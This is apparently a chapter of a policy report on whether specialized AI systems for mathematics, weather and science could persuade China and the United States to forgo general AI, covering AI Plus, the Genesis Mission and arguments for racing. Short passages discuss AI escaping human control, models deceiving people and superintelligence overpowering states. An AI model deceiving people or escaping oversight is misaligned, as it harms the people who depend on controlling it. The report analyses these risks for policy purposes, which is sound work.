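Weather services adopted these systems faster than governments adopt most things, and they readily used foreign ones. In 2023, ECMWF, a European public institution, began publishing experimental forecasts from GraphCast and from Pangu-Weather, which was built by Huawei, a company under American sanctions.

ECMWF also built its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which became operational in February 2025. An ensemble version followed in July. ECMWF reported that AIFS outperformed its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. AIFS has a coarser grid, with points about 30 kilometers apart, compared with 9 for the physics-based model. ECMWF runs the two models side by side.

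The China Meteorological Administration introduced three AI systems in June 2024: Fengqing for global forecasts, Fenglei for the next few hours and Fengshun for weeks ahead. In December 2025, the American weather agency, NOAA, began using its own AI models operationally. It had started with GraphCast and trained it further on American data. An AI forecast used 0.3% of the computing needed by the agency's conventional global model, though NOAA acknowledged that the first version was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones.

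All of these systems are specialized. Microsoft's Aurora is somewhat broader because it also predicts air pollution and ocean waves, but it can't write an email or prove a theorem. Through December 2025, general language models had not taken over the forecasting itself at any of these services. The claim that they still trail in 2026 is inferred from the systems in use, not from a direct comparison between AIFS or GenCast and a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

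### Why general models caught up in mathematics first

Good feedback explains why AI succeeded in both mathematics and weather forecasting, but not why general models caught up in only one of them. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, groups the two fields together in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) because both offer ample data and fast, clear feedback, as protein structures did for AlphaFold.

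The clearest difference between the two fields is the form of their data. Mathematics is already text, and even in Lean, every statement and tactic is a string of characters. AlphaProof's network began as a small language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics before it was trained to prove theorems. A company with a larger language model already had most of what it needed for mathematics. The state of the atmosphere, by contrast, is a grid of hundreds of millions of measurements, and a model trained on everything ever written about storms would not have been trained to predict such a grid six hours ahead.

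The two fields also differ in their feedback. Lean can check a new proof at any time, and a translator can keep supplying new problems, which gave AlphaProof 80 million of them. Weather has only one real history, and the years on which DeepMind trained GraphCast, 1979 to 2017, contain about 57,000 six-hour steps. More computing can produce simulations but not more real weather. And while a proof is either valid or not, a forecast is only more or less wrong, so checking a forecast gives a model less new information to build on.

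Companies have also had a stronger reason to train general models on mathematics than on weather forecasting. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University attributes corporate interest in mathematics to a belief that mathematical precision is part of "the key to general intelligence". A company that believes this will expect practice at proofs to improve its model's reasoning in other areas, but has less reason to expect that from practice at predicting the weather.

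Specialized weather models may not keep their lead. Companies could train a general model directly on weather data. A general model could also design a better specialized one, as human researchers do now, and the best forecasts would then come from a specialized system that a general one had designed. That might not matter to a weather service, but it should matter to someone campaigning against general AI, because giving up the general model would then mean giving up the next improvement in forecasts.

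### What a short lead does to the argument

A rival could have accepted in 2024 that the best AI for mathematics was specialized, but that claim was outdated by July 2025. Finnemore and Sikkink's examples of successful norms took decades to spread. A campaign that depends on a one-year lead would have to replace its main example many times before it persuaded a critical mass of states.

In the decision model, a general model that only matches specialized systems in mathematics doesn't raise E, the extra value of generality. Suppose a government values AI for mathematics at 10. If both kinds of system deliver all of that value, the 10 is part of both N and T, and general AI adds nothing. If a general model delivers 15 while specialized systems still deliver 10, it adds 5 to E. But even before general models pull ahead, a government that has seen them match specialized ones in mathematics within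 a year may expect the same in chemistry or engineering and raise its estimate of T for those fields.

A campaigner can still use specialized provers such as AxiomProver to show that a country could have excellent AI for mathematics without a model that also writes advertising and runs computers. This is a weaker claim than saying that only a specialized system can do the mathematics, and a government that already pays for a general model has little reason to care about it.

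Weather forecasting supports the strategy better. A service that has AIFS gains little for its daily forecasts by waiting for general AI, so this part of E is close to zero. The same may hold in other fields with large archives of measurements rather than text, such as earthquake detection or medical imaging, although each would need its own evidence. It is much less likely to hold for law, programming and administration, where people work mainly with text. Those fields account for a large share of the pay that companies hope to capture with general AI.

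Even where specialized systems kept their lead, their makers also worked on broader ones. Google DeepMind produced GraphCast and GenCast while it developed Gemini. Huawei published Pangu-Weather in 2023 and announced Celia's perfect Olympiad score three years later. Neither company had to choose between specialized and broader systems, just as Baidu and ByteDance did not when they built their protein predictors.

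## China's plans for applied and general AI

Of the countries able to build general AI, China seems the most likely to be partly persuaded already that it can do without it. While the heads of American laboratories predict general AI within a few years, the Chinese government tells officials and companies to use AI in factories, clinics and offices. Some analysts conclude from government documents that Beijing is not racing to build general AI at all, while others conclude from the same documents that it wants nearly every kind of AI, including general AI.

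### The case that China mainly wants applications

In August 2025, the State Council started AI Plus, a program for spreading AI through the economy. According to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, the program aims for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for China to become an AI economy and society by 2035. It is unclear what the percentages measure, according to a Foreign Policy article summarized by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. A target for the share of firms that have tried an agent would be much easier to reach than one for the share of work that agents do.

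Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Chinese state media, reports that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had deployed AI by the end of 2025. Baidu, which sells AI agents, claims that 81% of Chinese companies already use agents in core production or management, which is hard to reconcile with the official figure. According to the same official data, the core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is three times the 2017 plan's target for that year and above its target for 2030, if officials still count the industry the same way.

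The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, made AI Plus part of national policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the earlier plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one centers on productive use.

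The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, lists uses for AI that include regulating power systems, breeding crops and diagnosing patients in local clinics. The plan also promises high-quality datasets for energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance. Specialized systems could do much of this work, and in some of these fields good datasets could supply their training data, as the Protein Data Bank did for AlphaFold.

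Later statements have also emphasized practical uses. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) describes a move away from technological development as the only goal. On October 16, 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for practical uses to drive technical innovation, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warned in an interview with the newspaper against concentrating on pure theory and competing over the size of large models. He would start with factories, where AI can inspect products, predict machine failures, schedule production and save energy.

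Officials also worry about wasted money. In August 2025, an official at the state planning agency promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" (Fortune, 2025). Guidelines from October 2026 threaten to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment (The Standard, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*, 2026).

Local governments had been building data centers with little regard for demand, which may explain why Beijing threatened people for spending too much on technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the plan reasserts central authority over where new capacity goes. Beijing could also use that authority to concentrate chips on a few very large models, so the threats don't rule out a crash program for AGI, even though a government preparing one would seem unlikely to make them.

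Several analysts infer that China's goal differs from that of the American laboratories. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The *Foreign Policy* article compares American fears about AGI with the missile scare of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. It suggests that Washington may now be making a more basic mistake by tracking how advanced each country's models are, when Beijing judges success by how widely people use them.

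Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, notes that AGI is absent from the Government Work Report, which sets priorities for a single year, but has a modest place in the five-year plan. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but has not staked the country's future on it.

### The case that China also wants general AI

The plan's reference to general AI comes in a passage on models and algorithms that encourages innovation in AI agents, robotics and other areas "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation. The next sentence promotes the "coordinated development of general-purpose large language models and industry-specific models", or "parallel development" in the version that *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* quotes. The government thus wants both kinds of model, not just industry-specific ones.

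Two more items in the plan fit this reading. Its goals for brain research include a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", and it proposes feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters. Training or running the largest general models takes clusters of that kind, while AlphaFold and GraphCast needed far less computing power.

Official interest in general AI also predates the plan. In April 2023, the Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, called for attention to the development and risks of general AI. The next month, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. The computer scientist Zhu Songchun had already founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence there in 2020, after many years in the United States. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls the plan's reference to general AI the first in a major national policy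 document since the Politburo's. It also calls the wording cautious, because "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method.

Chorzempa thinks Beijing and Washington are more alike than the usual contrast between them suggests. Both governments describe AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development as well as its use, and favor open-source models despite the risks. He quotes the Chinese plan on "fierce international competition", but in EUCLERA's translation that phrase appears in the opening chapter and concerns China's development as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Even so, a government that thinks of technology in these terms will probably put a high value on not falling behind (P in the decision model).

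Beijing's response to calls for slower progress is also evidence, though less clear than many headlines suggested. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced AI. When a reporter asked about it two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the ministry also urged countries to develop AI openly and inclusively.

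The Bulgarian news site Vesti, citing Bloomberg, presented this as a rejection of a slowdown and added that Beijing was still unwilling to accept outside limits on its AI development. But Guo's quoted words don't mention a slowdown, and he was responding to an essay that made several demands. Amodei had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States was withholding computing power.

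The episode therefore shows that Beijing objects to a slowdown that comes with measures to keep China behind. It shows much less about how Beijing would respond to limits that applied equally to both countries, which the two governments could take up in the AI dialogue they agreed to later that month. Still, a government satisfied with applied AI could have replied that it had no interest in a race to AGI and would lose little from a slowdown, but the ministry's reported statement includes neither point.

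Other Chinese commentators sound more open to restraint. A center at Fudan University noted that a conditional pause proposed by Anthropic would work only if both the United States and China took part. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants a halt to superintelligence, cites a Chinese expert's warning of "existential risks" once large models begin to deceive people. If such warnings reach the leadership, they could raise R, the loss that China expects from general AI. But they are not evidence that anyone in Beijing thinks specialized systems would be enough.

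### What 通用人工智能 means

Much of this disagreement depends on the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which EUCLERA translates as "general AI". The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, mean "general" in the sense of usable for many purposes. Costigan therefore prefers "general-purpose AI", meaning a tool with many uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasize humanlike intelligence. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* accepts either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence" and warns that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily have the connotations of "AGI".

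Good evidence supports the modest translation. The plan's next sentence applies the same adjective, 通用, to large language models, which Chinese companies already sell. Beijing's 2023 municipal measures treat large models as an example of 通用人工智能, so the term can cover existing technology.

The plan calls for exploring pathways to general AI, so the term must refer to AI more general than the systems already on sale. The Chinese term is also the usual translation of "AGI". The most plausible interpretation is that Beijing wants AI to become considerably more general but has not specified whether it should match people at nearly everything. Officials may have chosen the term partly to avoid that question.

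The translation matters for what China would give up in an agreement. Suppose its government values AI at 100 if AGI is included, specialized systems alone at 50, and specialized systems together with today's kind of general-purpose model at 80. Suppose also that R is 45, as in the earlier examples, and that mutual restraint has brought P down to 10. Under an agreement that permits only specialized systems, China would lose 50 in benefits. Adding P gives 60, which exceeds R, so it would refuse. Under an agreement that bans only AGI, it would lose 20, for a total of 30, and it would sign. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government could reject the stricter proposal and still accept one like Aguirre's, which allows general-purpose tools under human control.

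The ambiguity of 通用人工智能 could also cause trouble in drafting a treaty. A ban that used the term might be taken to cover the language models that AI Plus relies on, and Chinese officials would then have reason to refuse it even if they did not want AGI. Negotiators would do better to define the banned systems by their capabilities or by the computing power used to train them.

### Why Beijing emphasizes applications

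The plan gives economic reasons. Its opening chapter describes weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a changing population. The Foreign Policy article adds that Beijing wants to raise industrial productivity and spread Chinese technical standards abroad. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, writing for DigiChina, describes an older problem. State universities and institutes make a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than their counterparts do in the United States, and Chinese companies often fail to turn those breakthroughs into products. AI Plus addresses that problem whether or not AGI is close.

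Limited access to advanced chips is another likely cause. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian identifies chips and memory as the main limit on Chinese computing power and notes that Chinese models have consistently ranked behind American ones in evaluations over the past year. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) examines how China's AI sector is working around the shortage. Schaefer thinks American export controls pushed Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has. There is much room to do so, since a state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilization rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

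If chips are the main reason for China's emphasis on applied AI, that emphasis is partly a response to short supply and could end if supply improved. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' behavior to both industry constraints and government policy, which makes it hard to tell how much of the emphasis is China's preference.

Some officials and advisers also doubt that making language models ever larger is the best way forward. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes that Beijing is not relying solely on scale. A policy document from October 21, 2026 calls for several technical routes in AI, according to National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation and Industrial Innovation”* (2026). But someone can doubt this method and still want general AI. Research on brain-inspired systems,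 for example, may be another way to reach it.

The Communist Party's concern for political control could give it a more direct reason to oppose general AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability. Another minister said in March 2026 that AI must "remain under the control of people". Tegmark similarly argues that the party has nothing to gain from a machine that would take power from it.

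Official documents, however, mostly describe the danger of people misusing AI. The only specific AI risks the five-year plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and sits on a national political advisory body, did warn that AI could escape human control, but he was speaking as a delegate and not for the government. Leaders who mainly fear misuse may decide that general AI needs tighter supervision but see no reason to forgo it.

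None of the analysts discussed here attributes China's emphasis on applied AI to the example of AlphaFold or other specialized systems. They weren't looking for that influence, so they may have missed it. Officials who saw AI improve weather forecasts or factory inspections may well have become keener on applications. But the turn to deployment came in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had made general models popular and the United States had begun to restrict chip exports. Economic pressure and scarce hardware explain the turn well enough on their own.

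### How applied goals can require general models

A government can care only about applications and still want more general AI, because one general model may be a cheap way to reach many industries. Suppose that building a specialized system costs 10 units for each industry, while a general model costs 300 units to train and another 2 to adapt for each industry. For n industries, the costs are

specialized: 10n; general: 300 + 2n.

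For 20 industries, specialized systems cost 200 and the general model costs 340. For 100 industries, they cost 1,000 and the general model costs 500. The general model is cheaper for 38 or more industries. A country that wanted AI only for medicine and farming would have little use for a general model, but China has an unusually wide range of industries, and AI Plus targets nearly all of them, as well as schools, shops and government offices.

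This example assumes that the general model does each job as well as a specialized one, which is not true of every job. A general model would probably be a waste of money for weather forecasting, but it may be both better and cheaper for paperwork, customer service or programming.

The targets encourage the use of general models because agents count toward them. An agent that books travel, handles orders or runs an office process must understand ordinary language, and it usually relies on a general language model to do so. OhmyNews reports that daily use of Doubao, ByteDance's family of models, rose from 63 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 to 180 trillion in June 2026. Customers who depend on such models for daily work will want better ones, and their payments help fund the next generation. ByteDance also has a reason to keep investing because, as its chief executive, Liang Rubo, has admitted,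 its language models trail the leading foreign ones.

China's applied strategy overlaps only partly with the tool AI proposals. Aguirre would forbid systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable at once. That rule would easily allow a model that inspects welds, but it might not allow millions of capable agents working across the economy. AI Plus contains no such restriction, so a campaigner would be wrong to cite it as proof that China has chosen tools.

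However, most of these uses don't require AGI. According to the Foreign Policy article, Chinese industry also runs on small specialized models far from the frontier, and a factory with a reliable paperwork assistant may gain little from one that could also do physics. China could reach its 2030 targets with general-purpose models well below expert level. In that limited sense, it may be partly persuaded against AGI, since a ban on AGI alone would leave most of AI Plus intact.

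### What would show a preference for specialized systems

Policy documents are a poor guide to what a government will do. Qian complains that outsiders often mistake China's stated ambitions for capabilities, and the same caution applies to its intentions. A line about pathways to general AI or a long list of factory applications isn't enough to show whether Beijing is racing to build AGI or has decided against it.

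Budgets would be better evidence. If the state shifted money and computing time from general models to scientific archives and specialized systems, and explained that these gave better results, that would suggest a real preference for specialized AI. The accounts would need to be detailed, because the same data center can run a crop-disease detector and train a language model. Building the proposed ultra-large clusters mainly for weather, biology and engineering would also suggest such a preference, but giving them to the companies with the largest language models would not.

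A limit on training would be even stronger evidence. China already requires algorithm registration and security assessments for many AI services, but its main rules for generative AI, from 2023, apply to services for the public and exclude in-house research. They therefore do not cover a company that trains a more capable model without offering it to anyone. If the government capped the computing power or abilities of new models while continuing to promote AI Plus, it would be making a real sacrifice by giving up some generality.

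The five-year plan lists general AI among the things to explore. It doesn't argue that China can do without general AI because specialized systems meet its needs, or explain why those systems are not enough.

A larger supply of chips may be the best test of whether China emphasizes applied AI by choice or because it lacks computing power. Chinese manufacturers are working to make more advanced processors, and Washington could loosen its export controls. If Chinese developers then got all the computing power they wanted and the government still steered it toward specialized systems, a shortage could no longer explain the choice. If they used it to train much larger general models, the applied emphasis of 2025 and 2026 would look mostly like the result of having too few chips.

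## The United States: AI for science and the belief in a decisive lead

The American government also has a large program of applied AI. On November 24, 2025, Donald Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to problems in energy, materials, biotechnology and other sciences. It looks a lot like the national program of AI in science that Aguirre, an opponent of general AI, wanted. But Trump created it to help win a race, and several of the companies that supply its AI are trying to build general AI.

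### What the Genesis Mission does

The Department of Energy runs the program. It owns several of the world's fastest supercomputers and 17 national laboratories, some of which began as part of the atomic bomb project. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) puts the available workforce at about 40,000, including specialists from private companies.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the department to combine its computers, the government's scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories on one platform. Suppose a laboratory wants a new alloy for a fusion reactor, and simulating one candidate takes a supercomputer several days. The department could train a model on earlier simulations to estimate the properties of new candidates much faster. An AI agent would read the published research, propose alloys, use the model to estimate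 their properties and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory for testing. The results would become training data for the next round.

The order set a deadline of 270 days, or late August 2026, for a first working version. The department showed one on July 22, though FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* notes that some in the audience were disappointed to see a pre-recorded video. It announced its first 278 projects the same day. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that there were more than 5,000 applications and that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on building nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. By October the number of projects had reached 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance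 Super Intelligence* (2026).

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* gives the state of the budget in November 2026:

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | over $5 billion | promised |
| Commitments from companies | $2.5 billion | promised, partly as computing and access to models |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | both chambers of Congress refused |
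| Draft by a Senate committee for Genesis work in 2027 | up to about $468 million | awaiting a final compromise |

Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the program, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding". *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that he has also had to respond to reports that his office is taking money from other research. If those reports are right, part of the program is existing science spending under a new name.

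The program's goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Gil's account of the first year mostly covers the platform, the partners and the hundreds of datasets his teams have prepared for AI. These are useful foundations, but a foreign government looking for proof of what specialized systems can do would still learn more from AlphaFold.

### An alternative to general AI, or part of the race?

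The order defines the program as an effort to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery" and never mentions AGI. It calls for "domain-specific foundation models", meaning large models trained on the data of one science. DeepTech深科技's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department also began a project to develop such models with open weights, which others can download and run. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complains that coverage of Genesis is too centered on AI, when the point is that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering."

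The order is meant to advance AI itself as well as science, even though the details above sound like a preference for specialized systems. It promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". It opens by saying that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and it compares the program's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

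The program also includes general models. Its platform has a gateway through which researchers can use a leading commercial model of their choice without buying it separately. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the partners. In the alloy example, a specialized model would estimate the properties, while the agent that reads papers and plans experiments would probably run on a general one. Each new specialized model would then also make the general one more useful, as in Anthropic's protein-design test.

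Genesis's stated purpose therefore makes it part of the race, even though much of its content is specialized. The order contains no request that companies stop or slow their work on general AI. A campaigner could still welcome the new datasets, which specialized systems need.

Gil also hopes to persuade people by example, but in favor of scaling AI up. At a public event in February 2026, he acknowledged that many people in AI worry about scaling these systems up too fast. According to Broadband Breakfast, he thinks showing what the systems can do for fusion or quantum computing will win the doubters over. The same fusion result could serve as an argument for stopping at specialized AI or for building more powerful AI sooner. Gil has a budget, a platform and about 70 partner organizations to help him spread his interpretation.

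The program's vocabulary has become misleading. On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, as Mei Yang explains in a Chinese commentary on the change. In October the Energy Department described new awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Because the term now covers even a model that predicts the strength of an alloy, its use does not mean that Genesis has changed its goal to building machines far beyond human ability.

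### How Chinese commentators read it

The Central Party School trains senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party. In March 2026 its journal, *Study Times*, published an article on the "extraordinary measures" that the new Five-Year Plan demands for technological self-reliance. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* quotes a passage that lists "Project Genesis" beside the American and European laws subsidizing chip factories. According to the article, all three "utilize unconventional means", such as massive subsidies and localization requirements, "to compete for future industrial dominance".

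The description fits the chip laws better than Genesis, because the Genesis order doesn't dictate where companies must build things. The article was about self-reliance in general and does not reveal its author's view of AGI. But the author treated an American science program as a precedent for stronger state action in China. Trivium China infers that the article encourages Chinese officials to move faster and use a wider range of policies.

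Other Chinese readings of Genesis are similar. Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) describes it as a way to turn scattered federal data into "a strategic force". Huxiu's article discusses whether the United States can build the world's fastest machine for scientific discovery. It distinguishes the program from an attempt to train a bigger chatbot and reports scientists' worries that quick funding decisions will hurt long-term research. None of the three readings suggests that China could therefore manage with less general AI.

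The order encourages this reaction by presenting applied science as a contest for dominance, which gives a rival a reason to compete in applied science and little reason to compete less in anything else. This framing may even raise the positional value of general AI (P in the decision model). A program with the same laboratories and datasets but a different purpose, such as shared work on disease, might have drawn a different response. The order does instruct officials to look for opportunities for international collaboration, but only in one sentence near the end.

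### How the idea of a decisive lead reached Washington

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom built on this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered whether the first project to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant a lead large enough to let its owner achieve complete world domination.

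In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in basic technologies such as advanced chips. The government restricted exports of such chips to China the next month. Sullivan's argument was about technology in general and did not depend on AGI.

The two lines of thought came together in 2024. In June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that circulated widely in Silicon Valley and Washington. He predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, possibly enough to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The journalist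 Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was also racing to AGI.

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is its main case for winning, and a more ordinary one than Bostrom's or Aschenbrenner's. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote a few weeks later that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had turned out wrong.

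Some people in Washington expect the winner of the AI race to dominate the world, while others mainly want American companies to have the most customers. Both groups want to stay ahead of China, but they would need different evidence to change their minds. Those who care about market share might accept a treaty that kept American firms in the lead, but those who expect domination would fear that a single violation could let a rival become dominant.

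### The argument for racing, in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. General AI will be able to do AI research, so whoever builds it first can improve it faster than anyone else.
2. A small lead will therefore grow into a large one.
3. The leader will be able to turn superior AI into superior weapons, cyberattacks and defenses.
4. With these it could force other countries to obey, or stop them from ever building a comparable system.
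5. No country can be sure that its rivals will hold back, so each is safer if it gets there first.

A short lead might matter if automation makes research much faster. Suppose one country is six months ahead when it automates AI research, and automation makes research ten times as fast. In those six months it would make as much progress as people would have made in five years. If automation only doubled the speed, it would make one year's worth. The second step therefore depends on how much faster research would become, which nobody has measured for the systems in question. Research also needs chips and experiments, which may not speed up along with the thinking.

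The third and fourth steps need more than intelligence. A missile defense has to be manufactured as well as designed, and a country with nuclear submarines could retaliate unless its enemy found nearly all of them. A rival might also steal the leading model or reproduce its methods. Supporters of the argument can reply that a superintelligent system would find ways around such obstacles that people can't foresee, a claim that is hard to refute or support.

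### Two papers against racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the claim that racing is in a country's own interest. They argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely, because it could destabilize nuclear deterrence and leave safety researchers too little time for their work to help. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the supposed benefits of racing at much lower risk.

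In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing to build it would therefore be self-defeating. If China believed that an American project was about to make it defenseless, it would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project first. The race would also increase the risk of people losing control of the system. And if the race succeeded, whoever controlled a system able to overpower every foreign state could probably overpower Congress and the courts as well.

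The two papers differ on whether superintelligence would bring domination, but their arguments can be used together. If it would not, there is less to win, and if it would, the other side has more reason to fight before it loses.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back. People who favor racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would most like to race alone. Some invented payoffs for one country show the difference:

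| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when p is above one half, so inspections that make each country more confident in the other can solve the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + 3p. Racing is better however much the countries trust each other, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections.

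A government's ranking of the first two rows determines which table applies. A president who expects to control the superintelligence, and who doesn't expect China to strike first, may well prefer to race alone. This is the weak point in *The Manhattan Trap*, because the people it most needs to convince are the most likely to reject its ranking. They can also argue that inspectors might miss a hidden data center, or a software improvement that makes a small data center sufficient.

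Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer a partial answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think the great powers could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to a decisive lead. Racing alone would then no longer appeal even to a government that trusted its own engineers. But the threat works only if spies can tell when a project is close, and a mistaken strike on a data center could start a war.

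### Why a better medicine doesn't answer a fear of defeat

AlphaFold and the weather models are evidence of what a country gains from specialized AI, but the argument for racing is about what an enemy could do with general AI. A government could agree that specialized systems will cure diseases and make its industry rich, and still fear losing these gains to a country with better weapons.

Even strong doubts about domination may not persuade a government to stop, because the loss it imagines is so large. Suppose a government puts the harm of being dominated at 1,000, in the decision model's units, and the chance of being dominated at 50% if it stops and its rival goes on. Its expected loss from domination, P, is then 500. If the critics persuade it that the chance is only 10%, P falls to 100, which is still more than twice the model's usual value for R, the government's own expected loss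 from general AI.

The same multiplication applies to the dangers of building general AI. If the government also sees a 15% chance that its own project would lead to an equally bad loss of control, R rises to 150. With E, the extra value of generality, at 60, the sum of E and P is 160, which exceeds R, so the government continues. If specialized systems then reduce E to 20, the sum falls to 120 and the government stops. In such a case, the success of specialized systems can change the decision, but only after other arguments have made the government fear losing control about as much as it fears losing the race.

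Different evidence would bear on the belief in a decisive lead. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would test the first two steps, and a record of how quickly followers catch up with leaders would test the second. Some defensive specialized systems could also help. A program that found and repaired weaknesses in military software would leave less for a rival's general AI to exploit. But it would have to work against attackers far better than today's, and nobody can demonstrate that in advance.

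### Guardrails, second place and the talks with China

By the fall of 2026, the president firmly supported racing. In September, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he has also said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. On that view, the benefits of specialized systems have little bearing on whether to race.

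Trump nevertheless agreed with Xi Jinping, when they met in Beijing in May 2026, to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to a June collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. After their next summit, in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next meeting due by November. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

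The most concrete result is a channel for incident alerts, which some have compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on it in the talks before the summit. But Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. A runaway cyberattack by AI agents seems an obvious candidate, but a laboratory accident that stayed inside one country would be harder to classify, and its government would have more reason to keep quiet.

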